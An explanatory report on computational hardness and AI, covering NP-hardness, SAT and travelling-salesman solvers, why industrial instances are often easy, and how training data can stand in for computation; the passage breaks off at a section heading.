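# Can AI Systems Get Around Computational Hardness With Empirical Shortcuts?

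## What computational hardness means and what it leaves open

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as the input grows. One of its best-known examples is the travelling salesman problem (TSP). The task is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start, given the distance between every two cities. The TSP is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody has a fast method that works on every list of cities, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

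Yet in 2006 researchers finished solving a TSP with 85,900 points and proved that their route was the shortest possible. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes how the proof works. A heuristic (a method that often works well but has no guarantee on every input) had already found a tour of length 142,382,641, and the team still had to show that no tour is shorter. Their solver, Concorde, replaces the TSP with an easier problem whose best value can never exceed the length of the best tour. This gave a lower bound of about 142,381,678, less than a thousand units below the tour. Concorde then split the set of all possible tours into cases and bounded each case separately, until every bound was above 142,382,640. Since all the distances are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641. The computation took more than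 136 years of processor time, and checking the stored proof took about 569 hours on a single machine. The University of Waterloo keeps a list of such records, which begins with a 49-city tour in 1954.

A problem can be NP-hard even though people solve very large cases of it exactly. Seeing why this is not a contradiction takes some definitions.

### P, NP and reductions

An instance is one input to a problem, such as a particular map of cities. The problem is the infinite family of all such instances. NP-hardness is a property of the family, not of any single instance such as the 85,900-point map.

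An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on an input of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This is the usual formal meaning of "efficient". P is the class of yes/no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The TSP becomes a yes/no problem when we ask whether a tour of length at most L exists. The proof of a "yes" is such a tour, which a computer can check by adding up the distances.

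The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment makes a logical formula true. Here is a small instance with three variables:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y) and (not y or z) and (not x or not z)

Each bracket is a clause, and all four must be true. If x is true, then (not x or y) forces y to be true and (not y or z) forces z to be true, but (not x or not z) forces z to be false. So x must be false. That makes the two clauses containing "not x" true, and setting z to true makes the other two true whatever y is. The answer is yes, and anyone can confirm it in seconds by substituting x = false, y = false, z = true into the formula.

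Now add a fifth clause, (x or not z). With x false, z must also be false. But then (x or y or z) is true only if y is true, and (not y or z) is true only if y is false, so the formula has no solution. Convincing someone that a formula has no solution is harder than convincing them that it has one, because you must either check all eight assignments or give an argument that covers them all, as this one does. For large formulas, nobody knows how to keep such arguments short in every case.

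The method used here, called branching, is to pick a variable, follow the consequences and back up at a contradiction. According to lecture notes from MIT, it is the closest of the theoretical methods to real SAT solvers and has been the basis of the fastest ones since the early 2000s. The cruder alternative is to try all 2ⁿ assignments of the n variables.

| Variables (n) | n³ | Assignments (2ⁿ) | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
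|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster would extend the reach of this method by only about ten variables.

Reductions connect SAT to the TSP. A reduction is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, the Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a network of roads between n towns allows a round trip along the roads that visits every town exactly once. It can be turned into a TSP by setting the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and to 2 if none does, and asking for a tour of length at most n. Such a tour exists exactly when the round trip does, so a fast method for the TSP would also give a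 fast method for the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, and reductions from SAT showed that thousands of other problems are too. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

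### What an NP-hardness result claims

If P differs from NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size as that size grows. This is called worst-case hardness, and each condition in it limits what it rules out.

Because the claim is about every instance, a single family of bad inputs is enough to make it true, and researchers have built such families for Concorde. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) compared constructed layouts of points with instances from TSPLIB, the standard test collection that includes the 85,900-point map. The longest run on TSPLIB instances with up to 1,000 points took 129.2 seconds. The estimated running time for the constructed layouts was 17 days at 214 points, 216 days at 250, and more than 10²⁷ times 129.2 seconds at 1,000.

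Even smaller cases can be hard. *Lower Bounds on the Integrality Ratio of the Subtour LP* (2021) reports a 52-point instance on which Concorde ran for over two days, and estimates a running time of more than 1,500 years for 100 points. In one pair of instances, a slight change in how the points were spread over three lines raised the running time from under a second to over 1,000 seconds. So the number of cities doesn't reliably predict how hard a map is, and the 85,900-point record doesn't mean that Concorde can handle every map of that size, or even every map of 100 points.

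"As the size grows" is easier to overlook, and a recent episode illustrates it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT, which is SAT with at most three variables per clause, takes exponential time in the worst case. It is stronger than P ≠ NP. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis with a subexponential algorithm, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported. Anthropic also announced a refutation. OpenAI's proof comes with a machine check in the proof language Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the check covers a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. In early November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described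 the claims as still under expert review.

If they hold up, P versus NP would remain open, because subexponential time is still slower than polynomial time. Practice might not change either. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables as the size beyond which Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than brute force. If that figure is right, no formula anyone could write down is large enough to benefit. Results about how running time grows, whether encouraging or discouraging, don't establish the running time at any fixed size.

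Nobody has proved that P differs from NP. In late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analogous statement about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that this does not imply P ≠ NP, but reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked its proof.

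### What it does not rule out

The qualifications leave many ways to work around hardness. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes them and argues against the view that hardness caps what AI can achieve.

One can settle for success on most instances, or on the ones that actually turn up. Sorting gives a simple example. The algorithm Quicksort has a worse worst case than its rival merge sort, and an adversary who chooses the input can force it, but Quicksort is usually the faster of the two. SAT shows the same gap on a larger scale. "It's solved all the time in practice", the MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams remarks in an interview that Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* reproduces, and he points to its use in verification. (Why real instances are so often easy is the subject of the next section.)

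Some problems are also hard on typical inputs. Average-case hardness means that no efficient method solves most instances drawn from a stated probability distribution, called the instance distribution. The same problem can be easy under one distribution and hard under another. For example, nobody knows a polynomial-time method that reliably decides random SAT formulas whose ratio of clauses to variables is near a certain critical value. Average-case hardness is a stronger property than worst-case hardness, and as far as anyone knows, NP-hardness does not imply it.

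One can also accept an approximate solution. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Closing that gap would be worth very little to a delivery company and might take an enormous amount of computing.

Hard problems can also be solved when their size is fixed and enough computing time is available. The 85,900-point proof took 136 processor-years, which is a lot of computation, but feasible. How much extra computing time helps depends on how fast a method's running time grows with the size of the problem. With a thousand times more computing time, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle about 10 more variables, while one that takes 1.1ⁿ steps can handle about 72 more.

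The remaining ways around hardness change the formal problem. The theorem concerns an algorithm that receives only the instance, whereas a real planner may also have records of thousands of earlier cases or be able to run an experiment. Sometimes people can also change the task. In Gwern's example, engineers put lines or barcode tags on a warehouse floor so that a robot can always determine its location, instead of giving it human-level skill at finding its way.

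### Hard to approximate, and impossible to decide

Approximation does not always help. We can change the earlier reduction from Hamiltonian cycles by setting the distance between towns without a road to 1,000n instead of 2. If the round trip exists, the best tour has length n. If it doesn't, every tour uses at least one missing road and is longer than 1,000n. An efficient method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the optimum would tell these two cases apart, and so would solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem exactly. The same argument works for any other factor, so no efficient method can give even a very loose guarantee for a TSP with arbitrary distances unless P equals NP.

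The argument depends on strange distances, though, where going through other towns may be far shorter than going direct. If a direct trip is never longer than a detour, an algorithm that Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov discovered independently in 1976 always finds a tour at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest one. Other problems are harder to approximate. The Closest Vector Problem is to find the point of a regular grid in many dimensions that lies nearest to a given target. Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists results announced for an internal OpenAI model, including a proof that this problem is hard to approximate even within a factor that grows as a power of the dimension.

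Undecidability is a separate, stronger barrier. Brute force eventually solves any problem in NP, but no algorithm is right on every instance of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "loops". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. This proof, which goes back to Alan Turing in 1936, needs no unproven assumption. But it too rules out only an algorithm that is right on every instance, and many individual programs stop or loop for reasons that are easy to see.

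### Empirical shortcuts

In the rest of this report, an empirical shortcut is a method that finds good answers by relying on regularities observed in data or on the behaviour of the physical world, without a proof that covers every instance. The missing proof may concern the method's speed or the correctness of its answers. When Concorde finishes, its tour is guaranteed to be the shortest, but only past experience suggests that it will finish soon. A neural network that guesses whether a formula is satisfiable always finishes quickly, but its answer may be wrong.

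Whether an empirical shortcut works on the kind of instances where people found it has to be judged separately from whether it works on others. Success on familiar instances may not carry over to out-of-distribution ones, which come from a different distribution than the one the system was trained or tuned on.

In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) trained networks on an NP-complete problem from database theory, which is to decide whether one query's results always lie within another's, whatever the database contains. Exact labels are slow to compute, so they labelled a small seed set with a theorem prover and expanded it a hundredfold by rewriting the queries in ways that preserve the answer. The networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on fresh test data made by the same procedure. They then tested the networks on all 537,477,120 query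 pairs of a certain small size, and accuracy fell, even though answering "no" every time would have scored above 90%. Accuracy was lower still on a balanced set of larger pairs.

They also proved that the problem is not limited to this experiment. Suppose a fast generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, correctly labelled. The random bits it used to make a given formula would then be a short proof that the formula has no solution, since anyone could rerun the generator on those bits and check that it produces the formula. Most theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no such short proof (the assumption is written NP ≠ coNP). If they are right, every fast generator for an NP-hard problem leaves out some instances, and the ones it produces belong to an easier sub-problem. A high score on data from such a generator is therefore evidence about the sub-problem only. The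 theorem does not cover labels computed one by one with a slow exact solver, but the researchers had turned to rewriting because those labels take so long to compute.

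## Why solvers succeed on many real instances of hard problems

Engineers who check chips and software turn questions such as "can this circuit ever reach a forbidden state?" into SAT formulas. Solvers settle many of these formulas that have tens of millions of variables and clauses, but the same solvers fail on other formulas with only a few hundred variables. As with the maps in the travelling salesman problem, size alone doesn't make a formula hard. Researchers have proposed several other properties that might explain the difficulty, but the evidence for them is mixed.

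### How a modern solver works

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which adds a memory to the branching method described earlier. Suppose a large formula contains these three clauses among many others:

(not a or not c or d) and (not a or not c or e) and (not d or not e)

A run might go as follows:

1. The solver guesses that a is true, then that b is true, then that c is true. (The variable b occurs only in other parts of the formula.)
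2. It propagates, which means working out what the guesses force. With a and c true, only d can make the first clause true and only e can make the second clause true, so the solver sets both to true.
3. Now (not d or not e) is false, which is a conflict.
4. The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Both d and e followed from a and c, and b played no part. The solver therefore learns a new clause, (not a or not c), and adds it to the formula.
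5. It jumps back past the guess about b to the point where only a had a value. The new clause immediately forces c to be false, and the search continues from there.

The solver derives the learned clause using a rule of logic called resolution. If one clause contains x and another contains "not x", at least one of the remaining parts must be true, so we can join those parts into a new clause. Here, resolving (not d or not e) with the second clause removes e and leaves (not a or not c or not d). Resolving that with the first clause removes d and leaves (not a or not c). If the solver derives a clause with nothing in it, the formula has no solution, and the chain of resolutions proves this.

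Plain branching would not record the conflict. After changing the value of b, it could set c to true again and run into the same contradiction. With 20 unrelated guesses between a and c, this could happen about a million times. The learned clause prevents all these repeats because it rules out every assignment in which a and c are both true.

Solvers also restart periodically, dropping their guesses but keeping learned clauses. In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) compared restart policies on 2,145 formulas from one software-testing tool. The solver averaged 18.09 seconds when it never restarted and 6.09 seconds when it restarted after every conflict. The researchers did not expect constant restarting to be fastest on every kind of formula.

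Learning helps most when a conflict has few causes and the same causes would keep recurring. Formulas from bounded model checking, a standard way of checking hardware, often have this structure. Such a formula contains one copy of a circuit's rules for each time step, and it has a solution if the circuit can first reach a forbidden state at step K. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 766 circuits from a hardware-checking competition, increasing K until it reached 100 or the solver ran out of time. Running time grew roughly linearly with formula size for 333 circuits, faster but still polynomially for 268, and exponentially for 148. They could not classify the other 17. With a solver that branches but doesn't learn, only 169 circuits showed linear growth and 236 showed exponential growth.

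The labels come from fitting curves to the sizes the solver reached, so the growth could be different at larger K. Still, clause learning clearly helps, though about a fifth of these industrial families appear to scale exponentially even with it.

### Random formulas are much harder for their size

Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula contains three variables picked at random, each negated with probability one half. As the ratio of clauses to variables rises past about 4.26, the formulas change abruptly from almost all having a solution to almost none having one. Running time also peaks around this ratio, as *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* describes for one of the best solvers for random formulas. Well below the ratio, formulas have many solutions, and well above it, a solver reaches contradictions early. In between, it may have to search deep before detecting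 a wrong guess.

A clause with three variables rules out one in eight assignments, so a random formula with n variables and m such clauses has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions. This average falls below one when m exceeds about 5.19n, so above that ratio most large formulas have no solution. The change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable formulas actually happens at a lower ratio, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average.

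The ratio doesn't determine how long an individual formula takes. At the peak, running times for formulas of the same size differed by a factor of more than 100. Formulas with 600 variables took about a day, which was near the practical limit, while industrial verification formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables often took seconds. Solvers have improved since, but *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) reports the same contrast for Kissat, the solver that won all the main tracks of the 2024 SAT Competition.

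Even formulas at the critical ratio have some regularities to exploit. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* trained a decision tree with at most two decision points to predict whether such a formula has a solution. The tree was trained only on 100-variable formulas, yet it was right more than 65% of the time at every size up to 600 variables, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is still far from solving the formulas.

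### What makes industrial formulas easier

A good explanation would include a theorem that formulas with some property are fast to solve, and it would match observed running times. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* that no property proposed up to then met both requirements for a large share of industrial formulas.

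A strong backdoor is a set of variables such that, whichever values we give them, propagation settles the rest of the formula. A solver that knows a strong backdoor of 20 variables provably needs at most 2²⁰ tries, about a million. For a weak backdoor, only one setting has to lead to a solution. Earlier work that Zulkoski and colleagues cite found that weak backdoors often contain around 1% of the variables in satisfiable industrial formulas, compared with about half in random ones. But a solver has to find a backdoor before using it, and 1% of a million variables is 10,000, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings, more than any computer can try.

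A theorem also relates solving time to treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. In a formula's network, two variables are connected if they share a clause. If the network is nearly a tree, an algorithm can solve the formula piece by piece, storing only the possible values of the few variables where pieces meet. Its running time is exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the formula. Many industrial formulas have large treewidth and are easy to solve anyway. The circuits above show the opposite mismatch. Their formulas are long chains of similar steps, so a treewidth algorithm would scale linearly in K on every one of them, as Zhang and colleagues point out, yet CDCL solvers scale exponentially on 148.

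Empirical studies found that the variables in industrial formulas tend to form clusters with few links between them, a pattern called community structure. Modularity, a score that measures this pattern, is usually high in industrial formulas and low in random ones. Earlier studies found that solvers tend to run faster on formulas with high modularity.

Zulkoski and colleagues tested all three ideas on nearly 7,000 formulas. The table shows the share of the variation in the logarithm of running time that each statistical model accounts for, adjusted for the number of measures the model uses. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

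| Measures used | Industrial formulas from many sources | Formulas from one testing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses only | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus community structure | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus treewidth | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus weak backdoors | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus backdoors that allow for learning and restarts | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Best combination of five measures | 0.29 | 0.93 |

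Many measures were too slow to compute on every formula, so the rows cover different subsets and small differences between rows mean little. The columns differ much more. Size alone predicts running time well for formulas from one tool, but no measure in the table predicts it well for a mixed industrial collection.

Li and colleagues later did better by looking at communities within communities. Their model accounted for 83% of the variation in solving time across 1,880 formulas of several kinds, but only 48% for formulas from cryptography. They left out formulas that the solver finished instantly or not at all. In formulas they generated to specification, enlarging the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from 4.96 seconds to over 5,000.

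These are still correlations, and community structure alone can't explain why formulas are easy. Placing 100 copies of any hard formula side by side, each with its own variables, produces a formula with a modularity of at least 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, that is satisfiable exactly when the original is. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves that SAT stays NP-hard for formulas with good community structure under a wide class of measures, and that some highly modular random formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs.

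### Short summaries between parts of a formula

A newer proposal concerns what information a solver needs to keep as it works. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and we want to show that it never reaches 7. The solver only needs to keep the fact that the counter is even, not its exact value. The counter is even after each step because it was even after the previous one, so proving the claim for 100 steps takes about 100 times as much work as for one.

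Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, turned this idea into a theorem. They cut an unsatisfiable formula into k chunks and place a summary (an "interpolant") at each cut, using only variables that appear on both sides. They call the sequence of cuts and summaries a "proofdoor". Let n be the number of variables, c the largest number of clauses in a summary, s the largest number of clauses from the previous summary that any one clause in a summary depends on, and w the width of a chunk (a measure similar to treewidth, but for chains). The formula then has a resolution proof whose size is at most proportional to n × 3^(w+s) × k × c. This size is polynomial in n if w and s grow no faster than the logarithm of n, and k and c no faster than n. They also showed that an idealised CDCL solver that always guesses right finds such proofs efficiently.

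Zhang and colleagues checked whether a real solver does anything similar. They took summaries from a standard tool and found that the solver had learned them in order in 102 of the 133 linear families where the check finished, and in 7 of 18 exponential ones. The summaries usually stayed small in linear families and grew exponentially in most exponential ones. One circuit scaled exponentially for odd K and linearly for even K, and the size of its summaries followed the same pattern.

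This is the best match so far between a theorem and measured behaviour, but it concerns one type of industrial formula, and the check timed out on 109 linear and 53 exponential families. It also isn't much use for forecasting, since the summaries can take a great deal of computation.

The same experiments showed that the solver's success is fragile. In the linear families, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the clauses and of the variables within them, and occasionally swapped a variable with its negation. None of this changes the underlying problem, but solving time rose by 738% on average. Apparently the solver benefits from the order in which engineers' tools happen to write the formula.

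Solvers also miss short proofs. One can prove that two similar circuits compute the same function by matching their internal points one after another, from the inputs to the outputs. Goldberg (2026) argues in *On Structure-Aware SAT Solving* that CDCL does not follow a formula's structure closely enough to find this proof by itself.

People can use predictable running times without explaining them. SATzilla, a system that won medals at the 2007 SAT Competition, measured features of each formula, predicted how long each of seven solvers would take, and ran the one with the shortest predicted time. Gupta and Roughgarden (2020), in *Data-Driven Algorithm Design*, analysed algorithm selection as a learning problem. When someone picks one algorithm from a fixed list by its average performance on sample instances, the number of samples needed for a near-best choice grows only logarithmically with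 the list's length. This guarantee assumes that future instances come from the same distribution as the samples.

### When small changes remove the hard cases

Theorists have a different explanation for problems with numerical inputs. One such problem is linear programming, which means maximising a linear quantity, such as profit, subject to linear constraints, such as limits on labour and materials. The simplex method, from the 1940s, solves it by moving from corner to corner of the set of allowed solutions, and in practice it is fast even with millions of variables. But in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs that force it to take exponentially many steps.

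Spielman and Teng explained the gap between worst-case and practical performance with smoothed analysis, which Tim Roughgarden's review *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* describes. An adversary chooses any linear program, and then a small random error with standard deviation σ changes each number in the constraints. They proved that one version of the simplex method then has an expected running time polynomial in the input size and 1/σ. So the bad inputs are isolated, and real data, which contain measurement errors, are unlikely to match one exactly.

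Real linear programs consist mostly of zeros, and the theorem's random errors turn these into non-zero numbers, so the perturbed programs don't look much like real ones. Linear programming is also not NP-hard, since other methods solve it in polynomial time. And the approach doesn't transfer easily to SAT, where a clause can't be changed by a tiny amount.

Clustering, or sorting data points into groups of similar ones, is NP-hard in most of its natural forms, yet simple algorithms usually find the groups people expect. Some theorists hold that clustering is hard only when the points form no clear groups, in which case the best grouping is of little use.

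One way to make this precise is to call an instance 2-perturbation-stable if the best grouping stays the same when we multiply each distance by any factor between 1 and 2, with a separate factor for each pair of points. For several standard versions of clustering, polynomial-time algorithms find the best grouping on every such instance. One such algorithm connects all the points with the shortest possible tree and then computes which links to cut to form the groups.

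However, doubling some distances and not others is a severe test, and it is hard to check whether a dataset passes it. Roughgarden presents the assumption as plausible for real data, not as a measured fact. The idea also depends on what people want from the answer. A chip designer, for example, needs to know whether a forbidden state is reachable even when the case is unclear.

### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

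Structure doesn't always help a solver, even when a person can see it at once. For example, eleven pigeons can't fit into ten holes if each hole takes only one pigeon. A SAT formula can encode this with 11 × 10 = 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Each variable is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to sit in at least one hole. For each hole, another 55 clauses, one for each pair of pigeons, forbid both from sitting there. The formula has 11 + 10 × 55 = 561 clauses in total.

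Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. The same limit applies to CDCL, because when it reports that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses amount to a resolution proof. Neither a faster computer nor better guesses can remove this limit. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) explains that the difficulty comes from counting. Clauses are a clumsy way to express "these nine holes can't take ten pigeons", and any resolution proof must at some point use extremely long ones.

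People find the puzzle easy because the pigeons are interchangeable, and so are the holes. If a valid arrangement existed, we could relabel the holes so that pigeon 1 sat in hole 1, pigeon 2 in hole 2, and so on up to pigeon 10. We can therefore add those ten facts to the formula without changing whether it has a solution. Propagation then excludes pigeon 11 from every hole, and the solver reaches a contradiction without guessing. This is called symmetry breaking, and *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) shows how the program BreakID does it automatically and produces a proof that the added clauses are valid.

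The effect is large even at this size. *Symmetry Breaking for Answer Set Programming* (2010) reports tests with clasp, a solver for a related kind of logic problem, on a slightly different encoding of the puzzle. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, clasp took 47.28 seconds on its own and 0.02 seconds after symmetry breaking. With one more pigeon and one more hole, the times were 397.01 and 0.03 seconds. (Finding the symmetries took a few hundredths of a second more.)

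But the program has to find the right symmetries. In *Symmetry-breaking Answer Set Solving* (2010), one automatically chosen set broke only some of the symmetries in the pigeonhole problem, and running time still grew exponentially, reaching 130.87 seconds for 17 pigeons. With a different set, the same problem took 0.10 seconds.

The pigeonhole formula also has short proofs that don't rely on symmetry. Stephen Cook found one by adding new variables defined in terms of the old ones. These reduce the puzzle with n holes to the same puzzle with n − 1 holes, and repeating the step leads to two pigeons and one hole. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) gives the length of Cook's proof as on the order of n⁴ clauses, and describes later proofs on the order of n³. The exponential growth therefore comes from restricting the solver to resolution.

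### Heuristica and the instances people bring

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to some open questions. In one, Heuristica, P differs from NP, but NP problems are easy on average. Hard instances exist there, but people almost never come across them. Secure encryption can't exist in Heuristica because it needs one-way functions to produce hard instances on demand.

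The success of SAT solvers makes our world look like Heuristica, yet encryption still seems to work. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, argued in 2024 that Heuristica's definition doesn't describe what has happened in practice. It requires problems to be easy on average, whereas solvers have become good at many of the instances people bring to them. He suggested rethinking Heuristica or adding a new world, perhaps called "Practica", but he didn't know how to define it.

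SAT researchers have suggested that the hard problems are the ones designed to be hard, which fits encryption but not all hard problems. Someone trying to schedule eleven classes in ten rooms may create a pigeonhole formula by accident. As far as is known, nobody designed the 148 exponential circuit families to defeat a solver.

It may also be difficult to define "the instances people bring" independently of the solvers. When an encoding is slow, engineers rewrite it, simplify the design or check a weaker property, and they seldom publish the failure. The set of practical instances therefore changes along with the tools, and a mathematical definition of Practica would have to allow for that.

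## How training data can replace computation

The solvers in the previous section start with little more than the formula. A trained system has also learned from solved examples, whose answers may have taken years of computing or a laboratory experiment to obtain. Complexity theorists have partly worked out how much such examples help. They usually compare the examples with a more general kind of help, called advice.

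### Advice

Advice is extra information that an algorithm receives along with its input. It can depend only on the input's size, so every 100-bit input comes with the same advice. Its length must be polynomial in the input size n, but it can be arbitrarily hard to compute. P/poly is the class of yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve on every input when given the right advice.

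The definition includes some undecidable problems. Suppose we number all computer programs and let a string of n ones stand for the question "does program number n ever stop?" No algorithm can answer this for every n, because it would solve the halting problem. But there is only one such question for each length, so the advice for that length can be the answer itself, a single bit that whoever supplies the advice must work out.

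### One example that settles every input

Training data are a more restricted kind of help because they consist of particular inputs with their answers. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) defines a complexity class for algorithms that receive such data. It extends BPP, the class of yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm using random bits can solve with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each input.

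In the new class, BPP/samp, one fast program draws inputs at random, and each is paired with its correct answer. The definition doesn't specify where the answers come from. A second fast program, the learner, receives polynomially many of these examples and one new input. For every possible new input, it must answer correctly with probability at least two thirds. This is stricter than the usual standard in machine learning, where a system only has to do well on average.

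Huang and colleagues proved that BPP/samp is larger than BPP by combining an easy problem with an undecidable one. Here is a version of their construction:

1. The easy problem is whether a string of n bits contains an even number of ones.
2. The hard part is one secret bit for each length n, which records whether program number n ever stops.
3. If program n stops, the correct answer for a string of length n is "yes" when its number of ones is even. If program n never stops, the correct answer is "yes" when the number is odd.

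No algorithm can solve this problem without data. If one could, we could use its answer for the string of n zeros, which has an even number of ones, to determine whether program n stops, and no algorithm can do that for every n.

Now suppose the learner sees one example of length 4, the string 0110 with the answer "yes". The string has two ones, so "yes" must mean an even number of ones. The learner can then answer "yes" for 1001, "no" for 1011, and correctly for every other string of length 4. At length 1,000, one example would determine the answers for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

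Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can collect the answers to an undecidable problem, so they also give a version in which the secret bit is the likely result of running a certain quantum circuit, with one circuit for each input size. A quantum computer or a suitable experiment could supply these labels. The proof of this version needs the assumption that ordinary computers can't predict the results efficiently. The data give no advantage over a quantum computer, which could run the circuit itself.

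### Learning a quantum process by measuring it

The only hard part of the construction is computing one bit for each input size. A more natural example from the same work has many hard-to-compute numbers to learn, though still far fewer than the number of possible inputs.

The input is a list of p numbers whose squares add up to 1, and these numbers set the starting state of a quantum process. The output f(x) is the average result of some measurement at the end. If an ordinary computer could calculate f(x) efficiently for every process and every measurement, it could do everything a quantum computer can do efficiently, which most researchers doubt. But for any one process, the output has a simple form:

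f(x) = the sum over all k and l of B(k,l) × x(k) × x(l)

The hard part is finding the p² coefficients B(k,l), which depend on the process and the measurement but not on the input. Once they are known, the rest of the calculation is arithmetic.

With p = 2, for example, the formula is f = ax² + bxy + cy², where x and y are the two input numbers. Suppose an experimenter measures f = 0.2 at (1, 0), f = 0.6 at (0, 1) and f = 0.7 at (1/√2, 1/√2). The first two measurements give a = 0.2 and c = 0.6. At the third point, x² = y² = xy = ½, so 0.7 = 0.1 + b/2 + 0.3, and b = 0.6. We can now predict the output at (0.6, 0.8) without simulating or measuring it. The prediction is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.744.

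For general p, Huang and colleagues proved that a standard learning method trained on N random examples has an average error of at most a constant times √(p²/N). Halving the error bound therefore takes four times as many examples.

The proof that f is hard to compute only needs the case p = 1. In that case there is essentially one input, and the only difficulty is working out what the process does to it. One measurement gives the answer for that process, but a different process needs a new measurement, so the learner has not gained a general ability to simulate quantum systems.

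The number of training examples needed can also become impractically large. A system of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, can encode up to p = 2ⁿ input numbers, so with 30 qubits, p² could be about 10¹⁸. Huang and colleagues give a more general error bound, proportional to √(s/N), where N is the number of training examples. The value of s is low if inputs that the model treats as similar also have similar outputs. If s is small compared with N, the model predicts well even when each output is hard to compute.

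They also compared quantum and classical learning models in simulations of up to 30 qubits. Several common quantum models did no better than classical ones, even on data from quantum processes. A new quantum model beat all the classical ones they tried on data they had engineered to favour it. It led by more than 20% at large numbers of qubits, but the lead shrank as the training set grew.

In 2022, Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues published a theorem in *Science* about predicting the properties of ground states. A ground state is a system's state of lowest energy. The system has adjustable settings, such as the strength of a magnetic field. A learning algorithm trains on measurements of the system's ground state at randomly chosen settings, then predicts local properties of the ground state at new settings.

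The theorem assumes that the system's parts sit in a space of fixed dimension and interact only locally, and that the interactions vary smoothly with the settings. It also assumes that the energy gap between the ground state and the next state up never falls below some fixed value. This keeps the system in a single phase, with no abrupt change like the one from water to ice. For a fixed target error, the number of examples needed then grows polynomially with the number of settings. Laura Lewis and colleagues later reduced this to a number that grows with the logarithm of the system's size.

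Huang and colleagues also proved that no fast randomised algorithm without data can give the same guarantee for every system that meets these conditions, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for NP-complete problems. The guarantee covers only the average error over settings drawn in the same way as the training data, so the prediction may be poor at an unusual setting, and it doesn't extend across a phase change. It also assumes that measurements of ground states are available, but some systems may reach their ground states very slowly.

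### A training set is weaker than advice

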